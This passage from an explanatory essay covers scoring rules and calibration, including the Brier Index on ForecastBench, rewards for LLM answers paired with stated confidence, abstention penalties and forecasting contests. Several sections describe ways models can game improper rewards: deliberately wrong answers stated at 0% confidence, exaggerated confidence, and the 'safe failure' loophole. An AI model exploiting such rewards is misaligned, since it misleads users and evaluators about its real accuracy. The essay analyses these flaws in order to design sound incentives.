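For a single event, the square root of the Brier score is the absolute error, so the index becomes 100 × (1 − |q − o|), where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58 from stating 70% and 70 from stating 100%.

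A forecaster who believes that two independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and reports 70% for both, has a √B of 0.3 if both happen (probability 0.49), 0.539 if one does (0.42) and 0.7 if neither does (0.09), for an expected index of 56.4. If the forecaster instead reports 100% for both, √B is 0, 0.707 or 1 in the same three cases, and the expected index is 61.3.

| Independent events | Best report for a belief of 70% | Expected index, honest | Expected index, best report |
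|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 100% | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| 3 | 87% | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| 10 | 72% | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| Very many | 70% | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The forecaster can't know the outcomes in advance, and the average of a square root isn't the square root of the average. The root exaggerates differences among low Brier scores, so a forecaster gains by gambling on a very low one. As the number of events grows, B settles near its expected value and this gain shrinks. For a belief p and more than a few events, the best report differs from p by roughly (2p − 1)/(2N), which is 0.04 percentage points for a 70% belief and 500 events.

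This depends on the questions being independent. Ten questions decided by the same election result effectively count as one, so the best report for all of them is again 100%. The addendum acknowledges that many forecasting questions are related, but argues that ForecastBench covers enough subjects and time horizons, with hundreds of questions per model, to keep the distortion small. That seems right for ForecastBench, but the distortion would be a real problem for someone who used the index to score a ten-question quiz or to pay forecasters based on a handful of questions.

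The score also depends on when the evaluator takes the root. ForecastBench averages the squared errors first. Taking the root for each question and then averaging gives an inverted average of absolute errors, which remains improper however many questions there are. On a long series of events with a 70% chance, a forecaster who always states 70% scores 54.2 under the first method and 58 under the second. One who always states 100% scores 45.2 and 70, so the second method ranks the forecaster who exaggerates higher.

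### Same rankings, different trends

Switching to the Brier Index left the order of models on the ForecastBench leaderboard unchanged, because the index rises whenever B falls, but it changed the size of the gaps between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave 0.016 as the typical yearly drop in B for language models. That drop raises the index by 1.8 points if B starts at 0.20 and by 2.6 points if it starts at 0.10, while the inverted score rises by 0.016 in both cases.

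Progress that is linear on one scale is therefore curved on the other, so straight lines fitted to each give different forecasts. When the institute extrapolated Brier scores, it forecast that AI systems would match superforecasters in March 2027. Extrapolating the index with the same models gave May 2027. Kučinskas and colleagues call the shift an artifact of the modelling, and they had no strong evidence that progress was closer to linear on either scale. The two-month difference hardly mattered, because the 95% intervals were about two years wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, before either date, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

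A curved scale also causes problems when the set of questions changes. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives an example from ForecastBench's questions about prediction markets. To adjust for difficulty, the benchmark subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. It then adds the market's average squared error over all the questions and takes the square root. Superforecasters answered these questions once, in July 2024, and their adjusted score, before the average is added, has stayed at −0.0173. But as harder questions came in, the market's average squared error rose from about 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August, and the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6.

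Part of that fall would have occurred on any scale that includes the constant. An inverted score would have dropped by 0.021 for everyone, leaving the superforecasters' lead over the market price at 0.0173. On the index, their lead shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3, although neither their forecasts nor the market's prices on those questions had changed.

Dominus also found that the downloadable leaderboard file contains Brier scores until 4 March 2026 and index values afterwards, under the same column names, which could mislead anyone using the historical data.

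### What to print next to accuracy

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present this as an illustration, not a complete survey. They want every benchmark to add a calibration column, and they point out that the calculation needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer. Most benchmarks already produce the judgment. Long free-form answers are harder because it isn't clear what counts as right or what the confidence refers to.

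The Brier score (B), printed to three decimals with its scale named, is better to report than ECE alone, because a model can get a good ECE by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. Readers can use B and accuracy to calculate 1 − B, the Brier Index and the skill score against the model's own accuracy, but they can't recover the exact Brier score from an index rounded to a whole percentage. A column for mean confidence also shows whether the model is overconfident overall.

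The reader also needs to know what an uninformed forecaster would have scored on the same questions. Always stating 50% is often too weak a comparison. ForecastBench, for instance, shows forecasters the market price on market questions, and Dominus calculates that submitting this price unchanged would have given an index of 70.9 in August 2026. A forecaster who scored 68 on those questions would have done worse than one who copied the price, despite scoring well above the 50 earned by always stating 50%.

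Prophet Arena is a good example of how to show uncertainty. Yang and colleagues report a 95% bootstrap interval with each Brier score, ECE in a separate column, and the average return from betting on each model's forecasts. The returns are a useful check because even the best model lost money, although the models' Brier scores were similar to the market's.

Finally, the report should state how the evaluator obtained the confidence and handled refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or vice versa, and that users usually see only the text. For the always-certain model, this entry would be enough: "Accuracy 70%, mean stated confidence 100%, Brier score 0.300 (0 to 1, one probability per answer); a constant confidence of 70% would score 0.210; ten questions, no refusals."

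## Scoring an answer together with the confidence in it

A model that answers a question and states its confidence has some control over whether it is right, because it picks the answer, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over whether it rains. A proper rule that scores only the confidence therefore gives the model no reason to answer well, and can even reward deliberate mistakes. With the Brier score, this can be fixed by adding one point for each right answer and subtracting the squared error with a weight of at most one.

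### The deliberate mistake

If a model believes its chosen answer is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so its expected inverted score is 1 − p(1 − p). The expected inverted score is lowest, at 0.75, when p is 0.5, and reaches 1 when p is 0 or 1.

Suppose a model assigns chances of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the four options of a question. If it picks one and honestly states that option's chance as its confidence, its expected inverted score is 0.75, 0.79, 0.87 or 0.95 respectively, so the least likely option scores best. A model that answers "E" when there is no option E, and states 0% confidence, always gets the maximum score of 1. So does a model that answers "I don't know" with 0% confidence, if the evaluator counts that as a wrong answer. The log and spherical scores have the same flaw, because they also give an honest forecaster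 the same expected score for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right.

Economists know this problem from experiments on people. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe a subject who can't tell which option is right but knows that one is wrong, and who earns more by choosing the wrong option and reporting low confidence in it. They find a similar incentive in a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund. Participants did arithmetic in groups of four and got a bonus for guessing their rank correctly. In one version, only the group's top scorer earned anything for the arithmetic, so a participant with little hope of winning could do badly on purpose and collect the bonus for guessing last place.

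### One point for a right answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted a reward for training language models that would encourage both good answers and honest confidence. They chose

reward = o − (q − o)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is p minus the expected Brier score:

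p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is the penalty for misstating the confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p. So honest confidence is best for any given answer, and among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right is best. These are the two parts of Damani and colleagues' Theorem 1. The four options above now have expected rewards of 0.25, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.003, and the answer "E" gets 0.

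Under the Brier score alone, an honest forecaster with confidence p has an expected reward of p² − p, a U-shaped curve. Adding a point for a right answer raises the expected reward by p, to p², which increases from 0 to 1 as p does.

Averaged over a set of questions, this reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score, a − B. The three models that each got seven out of ten answers right score 0.40 (always certain), 0.49 (always 70% confident) and 0.681 (90% confident when right, 20% when wrong). An evaluator who reports accuracy and 1 − B can therefore add them, and no model can expect to raise the sum by misstating its confidence or deliberately answering wrongly.

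The incentive is weak on hard questions, though, because p² is nearly flat near zero. Finding an answer that is 15% likely to be right instead of 5% adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, while going from 85% to 95% adds 0.18.

### How much weight the squared error can have

Multiplying the squared error by a weight w gives an expected reward, with honest confidence, of

p − w·p(1 − p)

The slope of the expected reward is 1 − w(1 − 2p), which is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − w. The expected reward therefore rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if w is at most 1. At w = 2, an answer whose chance of being right is between 0 and 50% has a lower expected reward than one that is certain to be wrong.

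A developer can easily set w = 2 accidentally by subtracting a Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale from the point for a right answer. This doubles the weight and reopens the loophole.

For other scoring rules, Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the most that the penalty for being right can exceed the penalty for being wrong at the same confidence. Under the Brier score, this difference at confidence q is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which reaches its maximum of 1 when q is 0. The spherical score also has a maximum difference of 1, so it works with equal weight too.

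Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, extend the result to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. The closest earlier work they name is a 1966 article by Shuford and others, which added a constant reward for a right answer to a proper rule. Under their condition, a proper rule gives no reason for deliberate mistakes if and only if, as confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

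The scores for a right and a wrong answer at confidence q are the heights at which the tangent at q meets the right and left edges of the graph, so their difference is the tangent's slope. Checking one point is enough because a convex curve's slope is smallest at its left end, so if the curve doesn't fall there, it doesn't fall anywhere.

### Why the log score fails

If the log score replaces the squared error, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), where q is the stated confidence. When the confidence is honest, q equals the probability p that the answer is right, and the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

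| Chance that the answer is right | Inverted Brier score alone | Point for a right answer minus squared error | Same, with squared error doubled | Point for a right answer plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (sure mistake) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
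| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the expected reward falls from zero as p rises to 1/(1 + e), about 27%, and returns to zero only at about 65%. A model that is 60% confident in its answer would therefore get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence.

The cause is the penalty for right answers given with low confidence, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. A larger bonus shrinks the problem but can't remove it. With a bonus of 5 points, the expected reward still falls as the chance of being right rises, but only while that chance is below about 0.7%. Limiting the stated confidence does remove the problem. If the model can state only values from 1% to 99%, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence by at most ln 99, so a bonus of 4.6 points is enough. In practice the problem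 may matter mostly when a model is often unsure. Training with the log reward drove accuracy to zero in a toy prediction task that Damani and colleagues designed to be uncertain, but not on ordinary factual questions.

### A margin between right and wrong

With the squared error at equal weight, a right answer at 0% confidence and a wrong one at 0% confidence both earn exactly 0. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, who trained language models that use search engines and other tools, call this a "safe failure" loophole: a model that expects to fail gives up almost nothing by not trying. They propose a reward that keeps every right answer at least one point above every wrong one:

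- a right answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q²

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. The likeliest answer always has the highest expected reward, but confidence stays honest only if the two weights are equal, a condition that Xuan and colleagues don't state. The report with the best expected reward is

q = β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)]

which equals p when β₁ = β₂. If mistakes have twice the weight, a model that is 60% sure does best by stating 43%. Someone who knows the weights can undo the distortion, because the stated odds are the true odds multiplied by β₁/β₂, but a user who reads "43%" has no reason to suspect that the model means 60%.

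With equal weights β, dividing both payoffs of the margin reward by 1 + β gives the weighted Brier reward, which is 1 − w(1 − q)² for a right answer and −wq² for a wrong one, with w = β/(1 + β). Weights of one half correspond to w = 1/3, which Xuan and colleagues also tried. The margin therefore comes from giving the squared error less weight than the answer, and the new formula adds to this only if its weights differ. The effect on hard questions is large. An answer with a 10% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 10% has an expected reward of 0.07 at w = 1/3 and only 0.01 at w = 1.

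### Asking about confidence without changing the choice

Pęski and Stewart consider a more general setting, in which a person makes a choice and a researcher then asks for the person's expectation of some quantity that depends on it, such as whether the choice was right. They ask when the researcher can pay for the report so that honest reporting is the person's only best strategy, without changing which choice is best.

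It is always possible if the quantity is "aligned" with the payoff from the choice, meaning that the quantity equals the payoff, possibly rescaled, plus an amount the choice can't affect. A multiple-choice question with a fixed prize meets this condition because the quantity, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is the payoff divided by the prize.

Their payment scheme is a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a standard tool of experimental economics. The subject states a probability r that the answer is right, and a computer draws a number z uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If z is no higher than r, the subject wins a prize if the answer is right. If z is higher, the subject enters a lottery that gives the same prize with probability z. A subject who overstates r sometimes bets on the answer when the lottery had better odds, and one who understates r sometimes enters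 the lottery when the answer had better odds. A subject who honestly reports a probability p expects (1 + p²)/2 of the prize. Averaged over the draws of z, a right answer earns (1 + 2r − r²)/2 of the prize and a wrong one earns (1 − r²)/2, which is the reward of Damani and colleagues plus 1, divided by 2.

Some natural questions don't meet the condition. Suppose a test asks the same four-option question four times, and the researcher pays the subject for predicting whether at least one answer will be right. The subject can guarantee one right answer by giving four different answers, and can then truthfully report 100%. But the best way to do well on the test is to give the most likely answer all four times. Pęski and Stewart prove that no payment scheme can elicit the probability of passing a fixed score without distorting the subject's answers in this way.

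Partial credit can cause a similar problem for AI benchmarks. Suppose one answer has a 50% chance of full marks and otherwise earns nothing, while a second, better answer is sure to earn 60% of the marks. If the evaluator adds a Brier-type reward for the model's confidence that it will get *full* marks, the risky answer has an expected total of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the safe one 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. Asking the model for its expected mark instead fixes this, because the totals become 0.75 and 0.96.

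### Right, wrong or "I don't know"

Most benchmarks don't ask for a confidence. They give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that under such scoring "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes. They argue that this is one reason language models still state falsehoods with confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer mistakes.

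The old remedy, familiar from school exams, is to penalize errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50%, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. (The 2025 preprint of the article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A five-option exam that deducts a quarter of a point has a threshold of 20%, which makes a blind guess worth exactly as much as a blank.

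The same rule comes in several forms. Kalai and colleagues also give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version in which the expected value of answering is simply p − t. For a threshold of 75% they are:

| Form | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
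| Expected value p − t | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Each row is a shifted or rescaled copy of the others, so all three reward the same behavior.

To see how the scoring affects which methods developers adopt, Kalai and colleagues tested, on four leading models from late 2025, a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

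| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with 1-point penalty | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy and raises every score that includes a penalty, so a developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

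Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an "open rubric". If the threshold is secret, a model that abstains often scores better at high thresholds and one that guesses often scores better at low thresholds, so neither is better in general. If the model knows the threshold, it can guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and a single model can be best at every threshold. With the rubric in the prompt, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining every time would have scored higher.

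Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real life, so an open rubric tests a slightly artificial situation. A good incentive also doesn't guarantee good behavior. A model may lack an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, or it may not respond to the payoffs. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty.

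Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a threshold ignores how a model divides its remaining probability between wrong options and "I don't know". Suppose two models both give 40% to the right option. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Burns considers the first more dangerous. His score subtracts the total probability of the wrong options from that of the right one, then multiplies the result by one minus the probability of "I don't know". The first model gets −0.19 and the second 0.12.

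This separates the two, but the score isn't proper. A model that is 60% sure of one of two options has an expected score of 0.04 if it reports 60% and 40%, and 0.20 if it reports 100% for the option it favors. Burns says the aim is trustworthy behavior, not calibrated probabilities. The score may be useful for probabilities read directly from a model that wasn't trained on it, but as a training target it would push models towards complete certainty or complete abstention.

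### From one threshold to all of them

Like accuracy, a score with a single threshold ignores how far a confidence is from the threshold. Averaging over many thresholds, as the Brier score does, removes this limitation.

Suppose an evaluator counts a model with stated confidence q as answering at every threshold t below q and abstaining at every threshold above it. If a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 when the answer is right and −q²/2 when it is wrong. Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², which is again the reward of Damani and colleagues. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of averaging to turn abstention scoring into a strictly proper reward for stated confidence.

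Averaging the version with a penalty of t/(1 − t) gives a different reward because its penalties grow so large at high thresholds. A right answer then earns q and a wrong one q + ln(1 − q). A mistake loses about 3.6 points at 99% confidence and 5.9 at 99.9%, with no upper limit, as under the log score. But a right and a wrong answer both earn 0 at zero confidence, so making deliberate mistakes gives no advantage, unlike under the log score. This reward therefore suits a developer who cares about the difference between 99% and 99.9% but doesn't want to encourage deliberate mistakes. Its drawback is that it gives even less incentive on hard questions: an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.005, about half of what it has under the squared error.

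Tan and colleagues prove that, for smooth payoffs, every reward that makes honesty optimal without favoring deliberate mistakes is a weighted average of this kind plus a fixed margin, possibly zero, for being right. The designer of such a reward therefore chooses only the weight on each threshold and the size of the margin.

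## When the incentive to be honest fails: theory and experiments

The proof that an honest report gets the best expected score assumes that the forecaster wants the best average score on a fixed set of questions, values every point equally, cannot influence the outcomes, and faces an evaluator who records those outcomes correctly. Contests, payment schemes and benchmarks often break one of these conditions. Even when all of them hold, people and language models don't always report what the theory recommends.

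### Prizes for the top score

Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both say 70%, they tie, and a coin toss decides the winner. If one says 71% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, so their chance of the prize rises from 50% to 70%, while their expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. The rival can respond with 72%, and neither has a reason to stop before 100%.

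Adding questions doesn't solve this if one forecaster can guess what the other will say. On a hundred such questions, a forecaster who copies the rival on 99 and says 71% instead of 70% on the last still wins 70% of the time.

Forecasters who disagree can have an even stronger reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her rival reports 90%. If she honestly reports 80%, she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning, because she wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she reports anything above 90%, she thinks she has an 80% chance, because she then wins if the event happens.

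Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They showed that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Even a tiny bonus for winning can justify this. If a forecaster believes 70% and the rival says 70%, saying 71% worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.0001 but raises the chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points, so a bonus worth 0.0005 on the Brier scale is enough to offset the loss.

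*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) notes that forecasters in a larger field may accept a worse expected score in return for a more variable one, because only the top score counts. The best report also depends on what everyone else does. If four forecasters all believe an event is 70% likely but report 100%, they tie whatever happens, so each has a 25% chance of the prize. One who reports 99% instead has a 30% chance, because they win alone if the event doesn't happen. Reports like these contain almost no information about what the forecasters believe.

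This happens in real contests, such as the yearly one on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, to predict the US college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he modelled each team's chance of winning each game and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this hurts the organizer in two ways, because the winning forecasts aren't honest and the contestants spend effort predicting each other. A developer who cares only about first place on an AI leaderboard has the same incentive.

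### Contests that keep honesty optimal

An organizer who can pay everyone can pay each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. Honesty stays optimal because a forecaster can't change the others' scores. A contest with a single prize needs a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element makes honesty strictly optimal, because such a contest has only finitely many possible results while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports. In their own contest, each of n forecasters wins with probability

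1/n + (1/n) × (own inverted Brier score − average inverted Brier score of the others)

These probabilities always add up to 1. The forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival who reports 90% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80%, and a lower chance with any other report.

However, skill hardly affects who wins. Even if 80% is the true chance, she beats her less accurate rival only 50.5% of the time, and with a hundred contestants nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest forecasts can do better for one event and two forecasters without sometimes favoring the worse forecaster. The log score can't measure accuracy in such a contest because its penalties have no limit.

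When there are many independent events, organizers can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of getting the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. If every event has an 80% chance, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 90%, the first needs about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning most of the lotteries. Comparing average Brier scores would be as reliable after about 170 events, provided that both forecasters still reported honestly. Most organizers will probably not accept needing so many more events to ensure strict honesty.

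Exaggeration may not hurt an organizer who only wants a good combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite Lichtendahl and others, who found in 2013 that, in a common model of what forecasters know, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Witkowski's group responds that the best methods of combining forecasts beat simple averaging and can use honest reports. Their response seems right when the organizer also wants to know how good each forecaster is.

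### Risk and payment by lottery

The proof compares expected scores, so it applies to payments only if the forecaster values every extra dollar equally. Suppose an evaluator pays $100 times the inverted Brier score. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so gets $91 if the event happens and $51 if it doesn't. If this person's satisfaction grows as the square root of the payment, an extra dollar is worth more in the bad case, and the best report is about 65%, which pays $87.75 or $57.75. The expected payment drops by 25 cents, but the smaller gap between the two payments is worth more than that to this forecaster. At a belief of 90%, the best report is about 83%. A forecaster who enjoys risk instead reports a probability further from 50% than their belief.

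The standard remedy is to reward people with a chance of winning one fixed prize. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui popularized in 2013, the probability of winning is one minus the Brier score. The only possible results are the prize and nothing, so a person who prefers the prize does best by maximizing the chance of getting it, whatever their attitude to risk. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has a 79% chance of winning if they report 70%, and a lower chance if they report anything else.

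The researcher can set a participant's chance of winning without showing them a formula. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the participant wins when their stated probability, q, is above the smaller number. If it doesn't happen, they win when q is below the larger number. Their chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

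Hossain and Okui found that this rule drew out more accurate beliefs than paying the score in money. Each of their participants used both methods. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result with a separate group for each method.

The lottery still requires participants to combine their uncertainty about the event and about the random draws into one overall chance of winning. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, prefer a price list, which needs a weaker assumption. In each of its hundred rows, the participant chooses between "$8 if the event happens" and "$8 with probability 1%", then 2%, and so on. The computer picks one row and pays according to the choice there. The row where the participant switches gives the stated probability, and a participant who misstates it chooses the less attractive option in some rows. But a price list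 penalizes a misreport only half as much as the binarized rule.

### Questions that the forecaster can skip

A forecaster who believes 70% on half the questions and 90% on the rest has an expected Brier score of 0.15. Skipping the 70% questions lowers it to 0.09, even though the forecaster knows no more and still reports honestly. A published average over answered questions can therefore reward the choice of questions more than the forecasts. Adding up the scores creates other distortions, because a total of Brier penalties is lowest for someone who answers nothing, and a total of inverted scores favors anyone who answers more.

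The usual fix is to give every skipped question a fixed score. If a skip scores 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast, an honest forecaster never expects a worse score from answering a yes/no question than from skipping it. An evaluator who wants forecasters to skip doubtful questions can give skips a better score, such as 0.15. Forecasters then expect to do better by answering only if their probability is below about 18% or above about 82%. Those who answer still do best by reporting their true beliefs, because a fixed score for skipping only adds one more straight line to the graph of expected rewards.

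### Influence on the outcome and errors in recording it

A proper score rewards predictability, so a forecaster who can affect the event has a reason to make it predictable. Pęski and Stewart mention a builder who asks a contractor how likely the job is to finish by a given date, and shareholders who ask a chief executive about the expected profit from her own strategy. Suppose the contractor thinks there is a 70% chance of finishing on time and earns a bonus equal to one minus the Brier score. The expected bonus is 0.79, but stopping work and forecasting 0% guarantees a bonus of 1. As with a model's answers, the remedy is to add a reward for finishing on time that is at least as large as the maximum penalty from the squared error.

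In experiments on games, players who earn money for predicting each other may settle on predictable moves. Paying for both a decision and a forecast also lets a cautious person use one to insure against losing money on the other. Pęski and Stewart cite evidence that some participants do this. To avoid the problem, they pay for only one of the two, chosen at random.

A published forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear a traffic jam is likely, so that after a forecast of q the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.5q. A forecast of 60% is then exactly right. But the forecaster gets a slightly better expected Brier score by saying 57.5%, which makes the chance 61%, because events are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%.

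Finally, a model gets its best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting the probability that its answer will be marked right, which can differ from the probability that it is right. Suppose an automatic grader marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. A model that is 90% sure of its answer then has an 82% chance of being marked right, so it should report 82%. A model that is certain should report 90%. A poor score can therefore come from grading errors, and a model trained with such a grader would learn to understate its confidence.

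### Experiments with people

A proof that honesty is optimal doesn't establish that people will be honest, and checking whether they are requires knowing what they believe. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) avoided this problem by telling participants the probability they would be asked to report. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it was red, such as three in ten. Participants were then asked to state that chance, so an honest participant only had to repeat the number on the screen. The binarized rule then decided whether they won $8.

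About 60 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh took part in each version, and each student answered ten such questions. The researchers told all of them that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else participants learned about the payoffs.

| What participants learned | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% | Reports that moved towards 50% when the true chance wasn't 50% |
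|---|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the random draws, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Explaining the incentive made people less honest. Only 15% of participants who were given full details of the incentive reported the right number all ten times, compared with 50% of those given no details. The false reports were off by about 17 percentage points on average, so they weren't accidental.

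The payoffs may explain why. If someone who believes red is 80% likely reports 70%, their chance of winning drops from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Their overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. A person who looks at the two cases separately may like this trade. One participant mostly stayed near 50% after noticing that this gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Risk aversion over money, the problem that lottery payment solves, didn't predict who misreported.

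In a further test, 162 people chose among the pairs of winning chances without being asked to state a probability. The best choice depended on the chance of a red draw, which was 20% or 30%. Most didn't choose the best pair. When the chance was 20%, half chose a pair that corresponded to a report closer to 50%.

Participants in another version got no information about payoffs at first but saw their chance of winning after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues interpret this as the same pull towards the center, but more than half of the increase at chances other than 50% came from reports that moved towards the nearer extreme. This version is therefore better evidence that information about payoffs disturbs reports than that participants were hedging.

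The distortion can change a study's conclusion. The researchers repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's 2007 arithmetic experiment with 142 students. When the students knew nothing about the payoffs, women rated their chance of being top scorer 15 percentage points lower than men with the same performance did. When the students saw the payoffs, the gap was 4 points and indistinguishable from zero, because men's reports had moved towards the center.

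### Later replies

In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the pull towards the center. Their reanalysis checks the calculations, but not whether other participants would behave the same way. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a review of the experimental tests, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs all discourage honest reports.

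Healy and Kagel's results are more reassuring. Participants answered alone and also in teams of two who had to agree through a chat window, which let the researchers read what people believed and whether they planned to misstate it. On an easy question, about a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20, 97% of individuals answered 60% under the binarized rule with its payoffs on the screen, compared with 92% with no payoff information. Coders who read the chats found that 8 of 61 teams departed from their stated belief at least once under the binarized rule, 3 of 61 under the price list and none of 31 without payoff information. On hard questions, most errors came from confusion.

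The experimenters also tried an improper rule, a lottery version of absolute error, under which anyone who believes 60% does best by reporting 100%. Ninety percent of individuals still reported 60%, and so did every team. One team member had worked out that 100% was best but agreed to an honest report of 30% on another question. People often tell the truth out of habit or a dislike of lying, so honest reports under a proper rule don't prove that the rule caused the honesty.

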